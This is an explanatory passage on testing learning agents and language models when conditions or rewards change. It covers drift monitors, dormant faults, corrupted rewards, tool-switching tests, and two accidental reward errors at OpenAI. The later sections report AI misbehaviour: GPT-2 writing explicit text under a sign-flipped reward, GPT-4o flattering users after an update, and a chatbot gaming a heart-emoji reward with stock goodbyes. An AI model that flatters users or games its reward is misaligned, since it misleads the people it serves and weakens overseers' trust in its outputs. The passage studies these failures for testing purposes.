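If η is 1% and the neutral value is 0, an estimate of 100 falls to about 37 after 100 such updates. This helps when the old estimate has become less accurate than the neutral value, and otherwise does harm. The method needed no detector and improved on the original DQN and SAC algorithms in all six environments. But PPO, which doesn't reuse old experience, earned the most reward in three of them, including two of the three with changing physics. Choosing situations at random also requires a way to generate realistic ones, which is difficult when the observations are images.

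### Detecting degradation without the reward

A system that isn't told about a change needs some other sign of it. A falling reward is the obvious one, but it may take time to appear, and a deployed system may not receive rewards at all. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, monitor how well an agent's observations and actions predict what it observes next. Their main measure is

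P = I(S, A; S′)/(H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)),

where S is an observation, A the action that follows and S′ the next observation. H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty introduced earlier, and I is mutual information, which is the uncertainty about S′ that disappears once S and A are known. P can't exceed 0.5, and under normal conditions it averaged 0.33.

Hafez and colleagues trained 21 agents on HalfCheetah and subjected each to eight perturbations, for 168 trials in total. Their monitor tracks P and three related measures, and raises an alarm if any of them moves more than three standard deviations from its usual value. It detected the perturbation in 150 trials (89.3%), while the same limit applied to the reward detected it in 74 (44.0%). The median delay was 42 observation windows for the monitor and 184 for the reward. The reward often missed moderate sensor noise, among other changes, because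 the policy partly compensated for the noise.

The monitor had an advantage in this comparison because four measures have more chances than one to cross a limit. If the measures were normally distributed and independent from one window to the next, four of them would produce at least one false alarm within 42 windows about 36% of the time, compared with 11% for a single measure. The real measures are related, which probably lowers the figure for four, but the detection rate still needs to be compared with the alarm rate in runs without any perturbation. The delays are also hard to compare, because reward failed to reveal the perturbation in more than half of the 168 trials. The median delay of 184 windows therefore can't cover all the trials unless the missed ones were assigned a value. All three researchers work for Semarx, the company developing the monitor, and the result covers only one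 task.

A constant offset is hard for this kind of monitor to detect. Entropy and mutual information depend on how often values occur together, not on the values themselves. If every thermometer reading rises by 2 °C, each reading predicts the next one as well as before, so in principle P stays the same. The monitor can detect the offset only if the false readings change the agent's pattern of behaviour.

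### Changes that the current policy cannot reveal

Some changes have no effect on what a system observes. Suppose a building's backup boiler, which runs only in a hard frost, loses 40% of its power in June. The loss doesn't affect the heating controller's readings, actions or rewards until winter. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call such a change dormant, meaning that every possible record of observations and actions under the current policy has the same probability with the change as without it.

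No passive monitor can detect a dormant change, because its alarm depends only on the record, which has the same distribution with or without the change. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 5% of unchanged systems will therefore raise an alarm in exactly 5% of systems with a dormant change. A longer record or a better statistic doesn't help. This limit applies both to the monitor of Hafez and colleagues and to monitors based on reward.

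Testers can detect a fault in a component that the policy doesn't use by using that component on purpose. If a motor's effectiveness is g, a command of strength a produces a force of g × a. If the policy always sends a command of 0, the force is 0 whatever g is, but when a tester sends a command of 1, the force equals g. Nguyen and Huynh's method sends short test commands and compares each response with the predictions for a healthy motor and for a motor with a known fault.

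For example, a test command might be expected to produce speeds of 2 and 4 in two successive readings from a healthy motor, and 1 and 2 from one at half power. If the actual readings are 1.2 and 2.4, they are 80% of the way from the healthy prediction to the half-power one. Half power is a 50% loss, so this motor has lost about 40% of its power.

The method first works out which motor is faulty, choosing the test commands that promise the most useful information for their cost. It uses only coarse categories of response for this, so a mistake about the size of a fault can't mislead it about the location. It then estimates the size more precisely and corrects future commands. If G is the uncertain effectiveness, it multiplies commands by

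c = E[G]/E[G²],

where E means the average over the remaining possibilities. If G is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, then c = 0.6/0.37 = 1.62. This is slightly less than 1/0.6 = 1.67, the correction for a motor known to be at 60%, because overcorrecting is costlier if the motor turns out to be the stronger one.

All of this happens before the system knows its next task. For each possible task, the method predicts the reward with the corrected commands and calculates a cautious lower bound, which at 95% confidence is 4.36 standard deviations below the average prediction. If the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, the bound is 56.4, so the system would use a fallback policy for a task that requires at least 60. The bound's reliability depends on the model used for the predictions. The method also assumes that at most one component has changed and that this component still works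 to some known minimum extent, so it does not cover a completely dead motor.

Test commands take time and can interrupt the system's normal work, so Nguyen and Huynh limit how many the agent may use. A tester working in a simulator has more freedom. If the tester halves a motor's power and the reward doesn't fall, the agent may have coped with the fault or may never have used the motor. The tester can check the command log to find out which. If the motor was idle, the tester needs to repeat the test on a task that requires it.

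## Changing the reward of an agent that is still learning

The reward defines what an agent is supposed to achieve, whereas a faulty thermometer or a weak motor changes only what it can perceive or do. A change in the reward may mean that the signal has become noisier, that it has become wrong, or that the system's users want something new. An agent that responds well to one of these changes can respond badly to another.

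### Noise, corruption and a new goal

Suppose the occupants of a building press a button every hour to show whether they are comfortable, and the heating controller's reward is the share who say they are. A tester can change this reward in three ways.

| Intervention | In the building | Good behaviour | What to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise around an unchanged goal | The reward comes from one occupant, picked at random each hour | Keep the policy and average over more hours | The comfort of all occupants |
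| Corrupted signal, unchanged goal | A wiring fault reports the share who are uncomfortable | Keep the policy, or learn to correct the signal | True comfort, which the controller no longer receives |
| New goal | New tenants prefer cooler rooms | Find the new temperature quickly | The new tenants' comfort |

An agent should adapt quickly when the goal has changed, but not when the reward signal is corrupt. With the wiring fault, a controller that adapts quickly soon makes the building as uncomfortable as it can. A plot of the received reward would not show this, because that reward falls at the change point and then recovers as the occupants get colder. The tester therefore has to log the true reward separately from the received one.

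If the controller's score at 21 °C falls from 0.9 to 0.1, either the wiring has failed or the tenants have changed, and the controller can't tell which from the reward alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) cites a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that any agent can be misled if nothing is assumed about how its reward is corrupted. A corruption test is therefore fair only if the agent has other evidence, such as a second sensor, or if there is a known limit on how the signal can fail. Without either, the test measures how readily the agent changes its behaviour, and whether that is good depends on which of the two changes occurred, which the agent can't know.

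### Two actions and two speeds of learning

For example, an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions, A and B. Over 1,000 trials, A has given an average reward of 0.7, and the agent correctly estimates that B gives 0.5. The tester then cuts A's average reward to 0.3. The agent always picks the action with the higher estimate, so it keeps choosing A until its estimate of A falls below 0.5.

If the agent averages everything it has ever received from A, its expected estimate after n more trials is

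(1,000 × 0.7 + n × 0.3)/(1,000 + n),

which reaches 0.5 only when n is 1,000. Until then the agent earns 0.2 less per trial than B would pay, so it loses 200 in total.

A learner with a constant step size moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new reward. With a step size of 0.1, the expected estimate after n trials is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ. The estimate is 0.513 after six trials and 0.491 after seven, so the agent then leaves A and loses only 1.4.

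This verdict depends on the goal having changed, but a wiring fault could produce the same numbers. If A and B each give a reward of 0 or 1 on every trial and the fault reverses every reward, A's true average of 0.7 appears as 0.3, while B's average still appears as 0.5. The fast learner again leaves A after seven trials, and it now loses about 199 in true reward over the first 1,000 trials. The slow learner loses nothing because it keeps choosing A, the better action.

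Learning slowly, with a smaller step size, also makes the agent's estimate less noisy. Suppose the rewards haven't changed, and A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. With a constant step size α, the variance of the estimate settles at α/(2 − α) times the variance of a single reward, so it never shrinks to zero however long the agent learns.

| Learner | Trials before it leaves A | Reward lost if the goal has changed | Standard deviation of its estimate of A if nothing has changed |
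|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all trials | 1,000 | 200 | 0.014 |
| Step size 0.01 | 69 | 14 | 0.032 |
| Step size 0.1 | 7 | 1.4 | 0.105 |

The true gap between A and B is 0.2, which is less than two standard deviations of the fastest learner's estimate. Four unrewarded trials in a row lower its estimate for the better action from 0.7 to 0.46, and such a run occurs about once every 175 trials. The agent then leaves the better action even though the goal has not changed. The larger step size will always do better in a test that includes only real changes of goal, so the tester also needs runs with added noise and no change of goal.

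The length of the baseline period also affects how adaptable a learner appears. After the change, the averaging learner needs as many trials to switch away from A as it had before the change. With a baseline of 100 trials instead of 1,000, it would switch after 100 trials and look ten times as adaptable.

The direction of the change also matters. If the tester raises B's reward to 0.9 instead of cutting A's, an agent that always picks the option with the higher estimate never tries B, so it never detects the change. This is a dormant change in the sense of Nguyen and Huynh, and adjusting the step size does not help. The tester should either lower the reward for what the agent already does or report how often the agent tries alternatives.

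### Randomly flipped rewards

Between occasional noise and complete reversal lies a signal that is wrong some of the time. Wang and colleagues modelled this in work that later methods built on. In the simplest version, the true reward is 0 or 1. A true 1 arrives as 0 with probability p, and a true 0 arrives as 1 with probability q. If the agent knows both rates, it can replace each received reward with

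corrected reward = (received reward − q)/(1 − p − q).

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, a received 1 counts as 1.29 and a received 0 as −0.14. Apart from rounding, the average is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 when the true reward is 1, and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0 when it is 0. The corrected rewards therefore equal the true reward on average, although each one is still wrong.

The correction doesn't restore the lost information. If p and q are both 0.3, action A's average reward appears to be 0.58 instead of 0.7, while B's still appears to be 0.5, so A's lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.08. The correction widens the gap back to 0.2 but magnifies the noise by the same factor, so the agent needs as many trials to tell the actions apart as it would without the correction. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of samples that grows with 1/(1 − p − q)². Compared with a clean signal, the bound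 is 6.25 times as high when both rates are 0.3 and 100 times as high when both are 0.45.

The correction is more useful when flips begin partway through learning. Suppose p becomes 0.4 and q becomes 0.1. A's average observed reward falls to 0.45, which is below the agent's old estimate for B, so the agent switches to B. But under the new conditions, B's observed reward would average only 0.35. Correcting the rewards brings A's estimate back to 0.7 and makes it comparable with what the agent learned before the flips began.

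With more than two possible rewards, flips can also reverse the ranking. If A always gives a reward of 2 and B always gives 1, but the sensor reports 60% of the 2s as 0, A appears to average only 0.8. The general correction uses a table of the probabilities that each reward is reported as each of the others. In this example, it counts every received 2 as 5, which brings A's average back to 2.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on five Atari games with PPO. They report that it improved the average score by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%. In some tasks, agents trained on corrected rewards outperformed agents trained on the true ones. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the remaining noise led to more exploration. A tester who uses an agent trained on true rewards as an oracle baseline therefore cannot always treat its score as an upper limit.

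The method fails as p + q approaches 1, because the corrected rewards become very large. At exactly 1, the received reward no longer depends on the true one, and the formula divides by zero. When p + q exceeds 1, the received reward is informative again, and if every reward is flipped, the formula recovers each one exactly. Flipping half the rewards at random therefore destroys more information than flipping all of them, so the share of flipped rewards is a poor measure of severity.

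The agent also needs the flip rates. Wang and colleagues' method can estimate them, but only if an action always has the same true reward in the same state. In the two-action example the true reward varies, so the method can't distinguish an action that truly gives a reward 70% of the time from one that always gives a reward but has 30% of its rewards flipped.

*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2024) introduced a method that doesn't require knowing the rates. The method divides the range of rewards into intervals and models a perturbation as a move from one interval to another. For example, with intervals of width 2, a true reward of 7.3 moved down two intervals becomes 3.3. A network learns how often each interval occurs for a given state, action and next state, and the method treats the most frequent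 interval as the true one. It can pool evidence from similar situations, which Wang and colleagues' estimator can't do, but it presumably fails once a wrong interval becomes more common than the right one.

Chen and colleagues report that their methods came first, or within 5% of first, in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. These settings used the kind of perturbation that the new methods assume, which gave them an advantage. When the perturbation was continuous and suited the older methods' assumptions, the new methods only matched them. Both groups model a perturbation that stays the same throughout training, so their results show how well an agent can learn from a reward that is perturbed from the start, but not what happens when the perturbation begins partway through training.

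### Learning a new goal

Störck and colleagues, whose method of gradually forgetting old estimates appeared in the section on control tasks, also tested real changes of goal. In ChooseBox, an agent moves around a small grid and picks up one of two boxes. Picking the right box earns 1 to 10 points, depending on how quickly the agent reaches it, and picking the wrong one loses as many. The boxes swap roles after 500,000, 1 million and 1.5 million steps. Their colours stay the same, so the agent can detect a swap only from the reward.

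The other task is to land a spacecraft on one of two pads. The target pad switches at random, about eight times in a million steps. The agent also receives small rewards for approaching the target, so it gets evidence of a switch long before it lands. Störck and colleagues compared the learning agents with a frozen baseline, an agent that stopped learning partway. The figures are average returns over all of training.

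| Agent | ChooseBox | Lander, four fixed actions | Lander, continuous control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops learning partway | −0.6 | −110.9 | −37.0 |
| Standard algorithm (DQN or SAC) | 0.7 | −280.6 | −25.7 |
| The same with gradual forgetting | 1.6 | 14.3 | −0.3 |
| PPO | 0.1 | 24.1 | −0.2 |

On the lander with fixed actions, the standard algorithm, DQN, did far worse than the agent that had stopped learning, so by this measure it collapsed. Störck and colleagues suggest that DQN generally adapted poorly because it explores a lot early in training and little later. After the target moved, it may rarely have tried anything that would have revealed a better landing.

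All the results on ChooseBox are poor, given that a good run earns up to 10 points. A likely cause of DQN's poor results is its memory, which stores up to a million past steps for it to sample during training. At the first swap, the memory contains 500,000 steps with the old rewards. It contains as many steps with the new rewards only when the next swap is due, and from then on half of the stored rewards are always wrong for the current goal. DQN therefore resembles the learner that averages all history, even though each of its updates is quick. PPO discards old steps and should avoid this problem, but it failed to learn the task for some other reason.

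Under this schedule, an agent that always picks the same box happens to be right in two of the four periods and wrong in the other two, so its gains and losses nearly cancel. An average score near zero could therefore come from an agent that never adapts or from one that adapts too late every time, and only the curve around each swap shows which.

### A reward that the policy never reads

Changing the reward tests an agent only if the agent receives the reward. *ARCUS-H* (2026), a small open-source project without peer review, shows how easy this is to overlook. It compares trained agents in three phases of 40 attempts each, under normal conditions, then stress, then normal conditions again. One stress, called valence inversion, reverses the sign of every reward. The benchmark covers seven learning algorithms and nine tasks, with ten random seeds for each combination tested.

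A composite score tracks each agent's behaviour, and a "collapse" occurs when the score crosses a threshold set during the normal phase. All the agents are frozen, so "collapse" is not defined relative to a frozen baseline here. The project's main result was that an agent's normal reward had almost no correlation with how often it collapsed under valence inversion (r = 0.14, p = 0.364). Its interpretation was that high reward can hide fragility.

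After the developer presented *ARCUS-H* on the Hugging Face forum, a commenter pointed out that reversing the reward couldn't change the agents' actions. Their weights were fixed during the test, and they chose actions based only on the observation. The developer agreed that the reversal affected only the logged reward and promised to put reward reversal in a separate category in a later version.

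The objection undermines the main result. Neither the policy nor the environment changed, so the agents must have behaved as before, apart from chance. Any collapses beyond the project's reported false alarm rate of 2% must have come from the reversed numbers in the log. The log shows a normal score of 5,000 as −5,000 and one of 100 as −100, so the recorded drop is larger for better agents. This may partly explain why the highest-scoring agents seemed the most fragile.

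The objection doesn't apply to the project's other three types of stress, because a frozen policy responds to all of them. They weaken the agent's actions, scramble them, or add an offset to its observations. The offset is observation skew, because the correct action for a given true state stays the same, although *ARCUS-H* calls it "concept drift".

A tester can check for this flaw by running the agent twice with the same random seed, once with the normal reward and once with the altered one. If the simulator is repeatable and the agent takes identical actions in both runs, the reward isn't reaching the agent, and the test measures only the scoring program.

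### Old rewards in the record

An agent with fixed weights can still change its policy by adapting through its context, and it can respond to rewards if they are part of the record it reads. For a language model, the reward may be a number, an error message from a tool or a complaint from a user. If the model averages the last 20 results for action A, it stops choosing A after 11 trials of the two-action example. If it averages all 1,000, it switches as slowly as the averaging learner, even though it needs no training to switch.

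How the system selects entries also affects what the agent reads. Many agents can't fit their whole history into the context, so they retrieve only part of it. Run and Ding warn that an agent that retrieves its highest-reward past attempts may favour behaviour that no longer works. After A's reward falls from 0.7 to 0.3, most of the high-reward attempts with A are from before the change.

One proposed way to measure how much old entries mislead an agent is to give it the same decision with different contexts after the reward changes. The success rates in this table are invented.

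| Context | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No record | 50% |
| Ten entries from after the change | 80% |
| The same ten entries plus old ones | 55% |
| The agent's own record, cut off at the change point | 78% |

Stale-context sensitivity is the drop in performance when the tester adds the old entries. Here the drop is 25 percentage points, which cancels almost all the benefit of the new entries. If the agent does well when given only the entries from after the true change point, but badly with the entries it selects itself, it is weak at detecting the change or choosing evidence, not at using the evidence.

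Adding old entries makes the context longer, which could reduce performance by itself, so the tester should add neutral text of the same length to the version without them. The old entries should have been good advice before the change, because weak advice is easy to ignore and makes the agent look more robust than it is.

The tester can then vary the number of old entries while keeping the new ones fixed. If recovery takes longer as the old record grows, the agent has the same problem as the averaging learner. An agent that ignores everything old will pass these tests, so the tester also needs a run in which the original conditions return. For language-model agents, Run and Ding suggest recording how long the agent takes to correct itself and how often it makes invalid tool calls, as well as its success rate.

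### Reversals in simple choice tasks

Psychologists have long used reversal tasks to study how people and animals respond when a choice is no longer rewarded. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a similar task given to people and language models. Both learned the correct responses to several stimuli before the rule switched without warning. On the first trial after the switch, accuracy fell to nearly 0% for both.

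People and models were both right to follow the old rule on the first trial after the change, even though it failed, because they had not yet seen evidence of the change. The next trials are more informative. In some sessions, both people and models recovered after a single error, which suggests they had inferred that the whole rule had switched. In others they improved gradually, as a learner would if it had to correct each response separately. When comparing agents, a tester should therefore leave out the first trial and check whether an error on one stimulus improves responses to the others.

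*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a less consistent result from testing Centaur, a language model intended to imitate human participants in psychology experiments. Centaur chose repeatedly between two options, and after 50 trials the better option became the worse one. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly towards the option that was now better. Its behaviour varied greatly between random seeds, and in some runs it didn't shift at all, even though its training data included a similar task with several reversals.

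The study also included a simple model that tends to repeat its previous choice. Such a model can predict recorded choices reasonably well because people usually repeat themselves. Accurate predictions of someone else's choices are therefore weak evidence of adaptation. To test adaptation, the tester has to let the model make its own choices and receive the resulting rewards.

### Tools that stop working during a session

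A more realistic test is to change which tools work while a language-model agent is using them. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents a series of scheduling tasks and 15 simulated tools for the main step. The tools all did the same job under different names, but they were split into three groups of five, and only one group worked at a time. Calls to the other two groups returned only a failure message.

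Group A worked for the first 15 turns of the session, and B worked from turn 16. After turn 40, Ye split each session into three copies with the same record. A started working again in one copy, C worked for the first time in another, and B kept working in the third, which served as the control. Ye split the copies again after turn 65, and each complete path lasted 90 turns. Ye did not announce the changes to the agents or alter the tool descriptions. The full record of old successes and failures remained visible.

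Ye tested four models with 16 runs each. A turn counted as complete if the agent called at least one working tool, used the required supporting tools and took no forbidden action, even if it also called broken tools. The table covers the turns after the first split.

| Model | Turns completed: B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time | Share of calls that went to C when C worked |
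|---|---|---|---|---|
| mimo-v2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 17% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 40% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 23% |
| gpt-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 25% |

Switching to C reduced completion by 11 percentage points for gpt-5.5 and by 28 to 41 for the other models, compared with the run without a change. Going back to A was easier for every model. The record contained successes with A from the start of the session, whereas any earlier attempts with C had failed. Old failures can therefore mislead an agent as much as old successes can, by discouraging it from trying a tool that now works.

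After the switch to C, gpt-5.5 called all three groups in 51% of turns, so its high completion rate doesn't mean that it had worked out which group to use. It hedged even without a change, sending only 52% of its calls to B. This strategy is sensible if failed calls carry no penalty, as in this test. Ye notes that in real use the extra calls could slow the agent down or exceed a service's limits. If the test had penalized every failed call, gpt-5.5 would have lost some of its advantage.

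The model deepseek-v4-pro tended to pick one group early in the session and stay with it. In some runs almost all its calls went to the working group, and in others almost none did, so its average share of 40% describes few of the runs well. Reporting the spread across runs is especially important for agents that behave this way.

Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. With this instruction, gpt-5.5 and deepseek-v4-pro always included C's tools once C worked. Without it, they had left them out in 18% and 36% of turns, respectively. For gemini-3.5-flash-lite, the share of turns without C's tools fell only slightly, from 61% to 52%, and for mimo-v2.5 it rose from 34% to 44%. The tests with the instruction had only eight runs per model, so small differences mean little. But the large improvements show that gpt-5.5 and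 deepseek-v4-pro had already been receiving the failure messages and had lacked a rule for acting on them.

The wording of the tool descriptions also affected how many groups the agent called. In a separate test with five groups of cloud storage tools, gpt-5.5 called all five in every turn when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but an average of 1.15 when the descriptions presented them as rival providers. Ye made 64 such comparisons across four models and two sets of tools, and in 53 of them the agent called fewer groups when the tools appeared to be rivals. Neither wording revealed which group worked. A tester who rewrites the descriptions between tests of two versions of an agent could mistake the effect of the wording for a difference in adaptability.

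In Ye's test, the working group of tools always works and the others always fail, so switching after a single failure is always right. Ye suggests making the tools' reliability random in future work. That could reverse the conclusion about the added instruction, because an agent following it would, on about one call in ten, abandon a tool that works 90% of the time.

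## Two accidental reward changes in language-model training

Ye's agents had fixed weights and could learn about a change only from their record. During a language model's training, however, the reward changes the weights, so an error in the reward can affect every answer the finished model gives. OpenAI has described two such errors. In 2019 a programming mistake reversed a reward, and in April 2025 an update shifted the balance between several reward signals.

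### A reward with a restraint

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful style. People read four continuations of the same passage and picked the most positive one. Five thousand of these choices were enough to train a second network, the reward model, to score any continuation. The reinforcement learning algorithm PPO then adjusted GPT-2 to raise the scores of its continuations.

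A model that pursues the score alone soon stops writing sentences. In a trial without any restraint, it produced strings such as "instantly easily easily easily". The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model, and maximised

R = r − β × ln(π/ρ).

Here r is the reward model's score for a continuation, π is the probability that the model in training produces it, ρ is the probability that the original model would have produced it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of ln(π/ρ) is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model in training has moved from the original. Gibberish is extremely unlikely under the original model, so a model that often produces it receives a large penalty.

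### Why the text stayed fluent

A rewrite of the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Their description is brief. It makes most sense if the first reversal applied to the whole of R, penalty included, and the second turned the penalty back the right way:

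−(r + β × ln(π/ρ)) = −r − β × ln(π/ρ).

Invented scores for three continuations show the difference.

| Continuation | Score r | Penalty | Intended reward | Everything reversed | Only r reversed (the bug) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Obscene but fluent | −2 | 1 | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 6 | −6 | 6 | −6 |

With the bug, the obscene sentence gets the highest reward, whereas gibberish would get it if everything were reversed. In theory, the best policy under the intended reward multiplies the original model's probability for each continuation by e^(r/β). The bug changes this factor to e^(−r/β), so the best policy favours the lowest-scoring text that the original model would plausibly write.

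That text was sexually explicit because the labellers had been told to treat sexually explicit or offensive continuations as strongly negative, even cheerful ones. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the passage. The researchers were asleep while it trained and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, published on 19 September 2019, gives the same account almost word for word but does not date the run. Both accounts come from the team that made the mistake, and both suggest a mechanism modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a factory worker stop the production line. Such a mechanism would have let any labeller who saw something wrong halt the training.

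### What a deliberate sign flip could show

Neither account reports a deliberate test, so what follows is analysis. A developer could reverse the sign on purpose in a short training run and record which monitors respond. Several obvious ones probably wouldn't:

- The reward that PPO receives still rises, as it did after the wiring fault in the heating example.
- The researchers had scaled the reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's text. Reversing the sign changes neither figure.
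- Fluency and the distance from the original model look normal, because the penalty still works.
- Even a separate sentiment classifier could miss the fault, since explicit text can be cheerful in tone.

Anyone who read a few samples would have noticed the problem at once. A deliberate flip therefore tests whether a person or program examines the model's output during training and can stop the run. The developer can also check the reward without training, by passing one cheerful and one obscene sentence through the complete reward calculation and confirming that the cheerful one scores higher.

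A sign flip reverses the order of every pair of answers with different scores, so its effect is about as large as that of any reward error. A monitor that detects a sign flip may still miss a smaller error.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them and agreed with what they said regardless of its merits. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes how the chatbot told a user that their joke proposal for a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential.

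According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Late that night the company changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The release, the complaints and the withdrawal were public, but the diagnosis of the cause is OpenAI's own. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates that statement to 29 April. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary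 reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and gives neither the weights of the signals nor results from a model trained without one of the changes.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, similarly report that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This account also comes from inside the company, but some outside evidence makes it plausible. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of human preference data from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But it describes research on whether training on such preferences causes sycophancy as mixed.

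### How small changes add up

OpenAI tests many adjustments separately, then combines them into one model for a final evaluation. In this case, each change had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how that can happen even if every separate test is accurate.

Suppose the original model gives honest and flattering answers equally often, β is 0.1, and the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one. By the formula for the best policy, the odds of flattery are e^(−0.2/0.1), or e^(−2), so 12% of answers are flattering. Suppose three changes then each add 0.1 to the reward for flattery. Any one of them alone raises the share to 27%. All three together raise it to 73%, more than the 57% obtained by adding their separate effects, although the score and weight of the primary signal have not changed.

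The final evaluation did examine the combined model, but with the wrong measures.

| Check before release | What it covered | Result, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users try the new version | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |
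| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels to use | Some found it slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | – | Not part of the release process |

The A/B test was unlikely to expose the fault because it counted the same kind of clicks as the new reward signal, so a model trained to earn approval should do well on it. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily.

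The accounts differ on what the experts noticed. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users. According to three employees they cite, the team also created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

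### One weight, varied on purpose

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a deliberate experiment by Meta with a similar signal, the heart emoji that people can attach to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which answers would receive a heart, and combined it with existing reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, varying only the weight of the heart signal.

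| Weight of helpfulness | Weight of safety | Weight of hearts | Helpfulness as a share of all weights | Change in hearts from real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 70% | – |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 64% | +9.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 54% | +28% |

Users sent more hearts to the two models trained on the heart signal, but both models scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness fell further when hearts had the higher weight, while safety fell by similar amounts at both weights. Han and colleagues explain that optimising more for hearts leaves less capacity to improve the other scores. OpenAI suspected the same mechanism in GPT-4o, in which a new signal weakens the old ones even though their weights aren't cut. The results make that explanation plausible but don't confirm it, because GPT-4o's reward weights are unknown. They also fit poorly with the claim in the paper's introduction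 that hearts increased while helpfulness and safety were maintained.

The smaller increase is less certain than the 28% increase. About one message in a thousand receives a heart, and each version answered at least a million prompts. A million prompts would give roughly 1,000 hearts for the baseline and 1,097 for the middle version, a difference of just over two standard errors. The 28% increase would be nearly six standard errors. Neither calculation accounts for chance differences between training runs, and the paper describes only one model at each weight.

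Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, the heart reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users sent. But optimising too much for this score led to repeated endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often send a heart to close a conversation warmly, which probably made a warm goodbye an easy way to raise the score. Han and colleagues also read answers from all three versions and found that the tone had become more positive and bubbly. None of their three reward scores was designed to measure whether the model agreed with users who were wrong.

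### Testing for the behaviour that went wrong

No source reports a test of this kind on the GPT-4o update, so what follows is also analysis. OpenAI could have trained versions with the thumbs signal at zero, at the planned weight and at twice that weight. If it had evaluated them only with the checks in its release process, the versions with higher weights might have looked better, so the experiment would have needed a measure of sycophancy to be informative.

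One such measure is how often the model changes its verdict when asked the same question twice, each time by a user who favours a different answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* warns that this rate depends on both how far the user's claim moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a claim divides the odds on an answer by 2.72. A model that was 90% confident drops to 77% and keeps its answer, while one that was 60% confident drops to 36% and changes it, even though the claim shifted the odds by the same factor. The tester should therefore also record the model's confidence before the user gives an opinion.

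The tester should also compare the new model with more than one earlier version, including one older than the version it replaces. OpenAI restored a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. A comparison with the March version alone would therefore have understated the problem. No baseline is likely to be free of sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it measured offered users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend since 2024.

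Training every combination of three changes takes eight runs. One round of training in Meta's experiment occupied 256 processors for one to two days, so eight runs at that scale would take roughly 50,000 to 100,000 processor-hours. A smaller model needs less compute but may respond differently. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) takes this approach, comparing six versions of a 3-billion-parameter model that differ only in the weights of three reward terms and measuring sycophancy before and after training. It tests each version on the benchmark it was trained on, so the design can't show whether the effect extends to other kinds of conversation.

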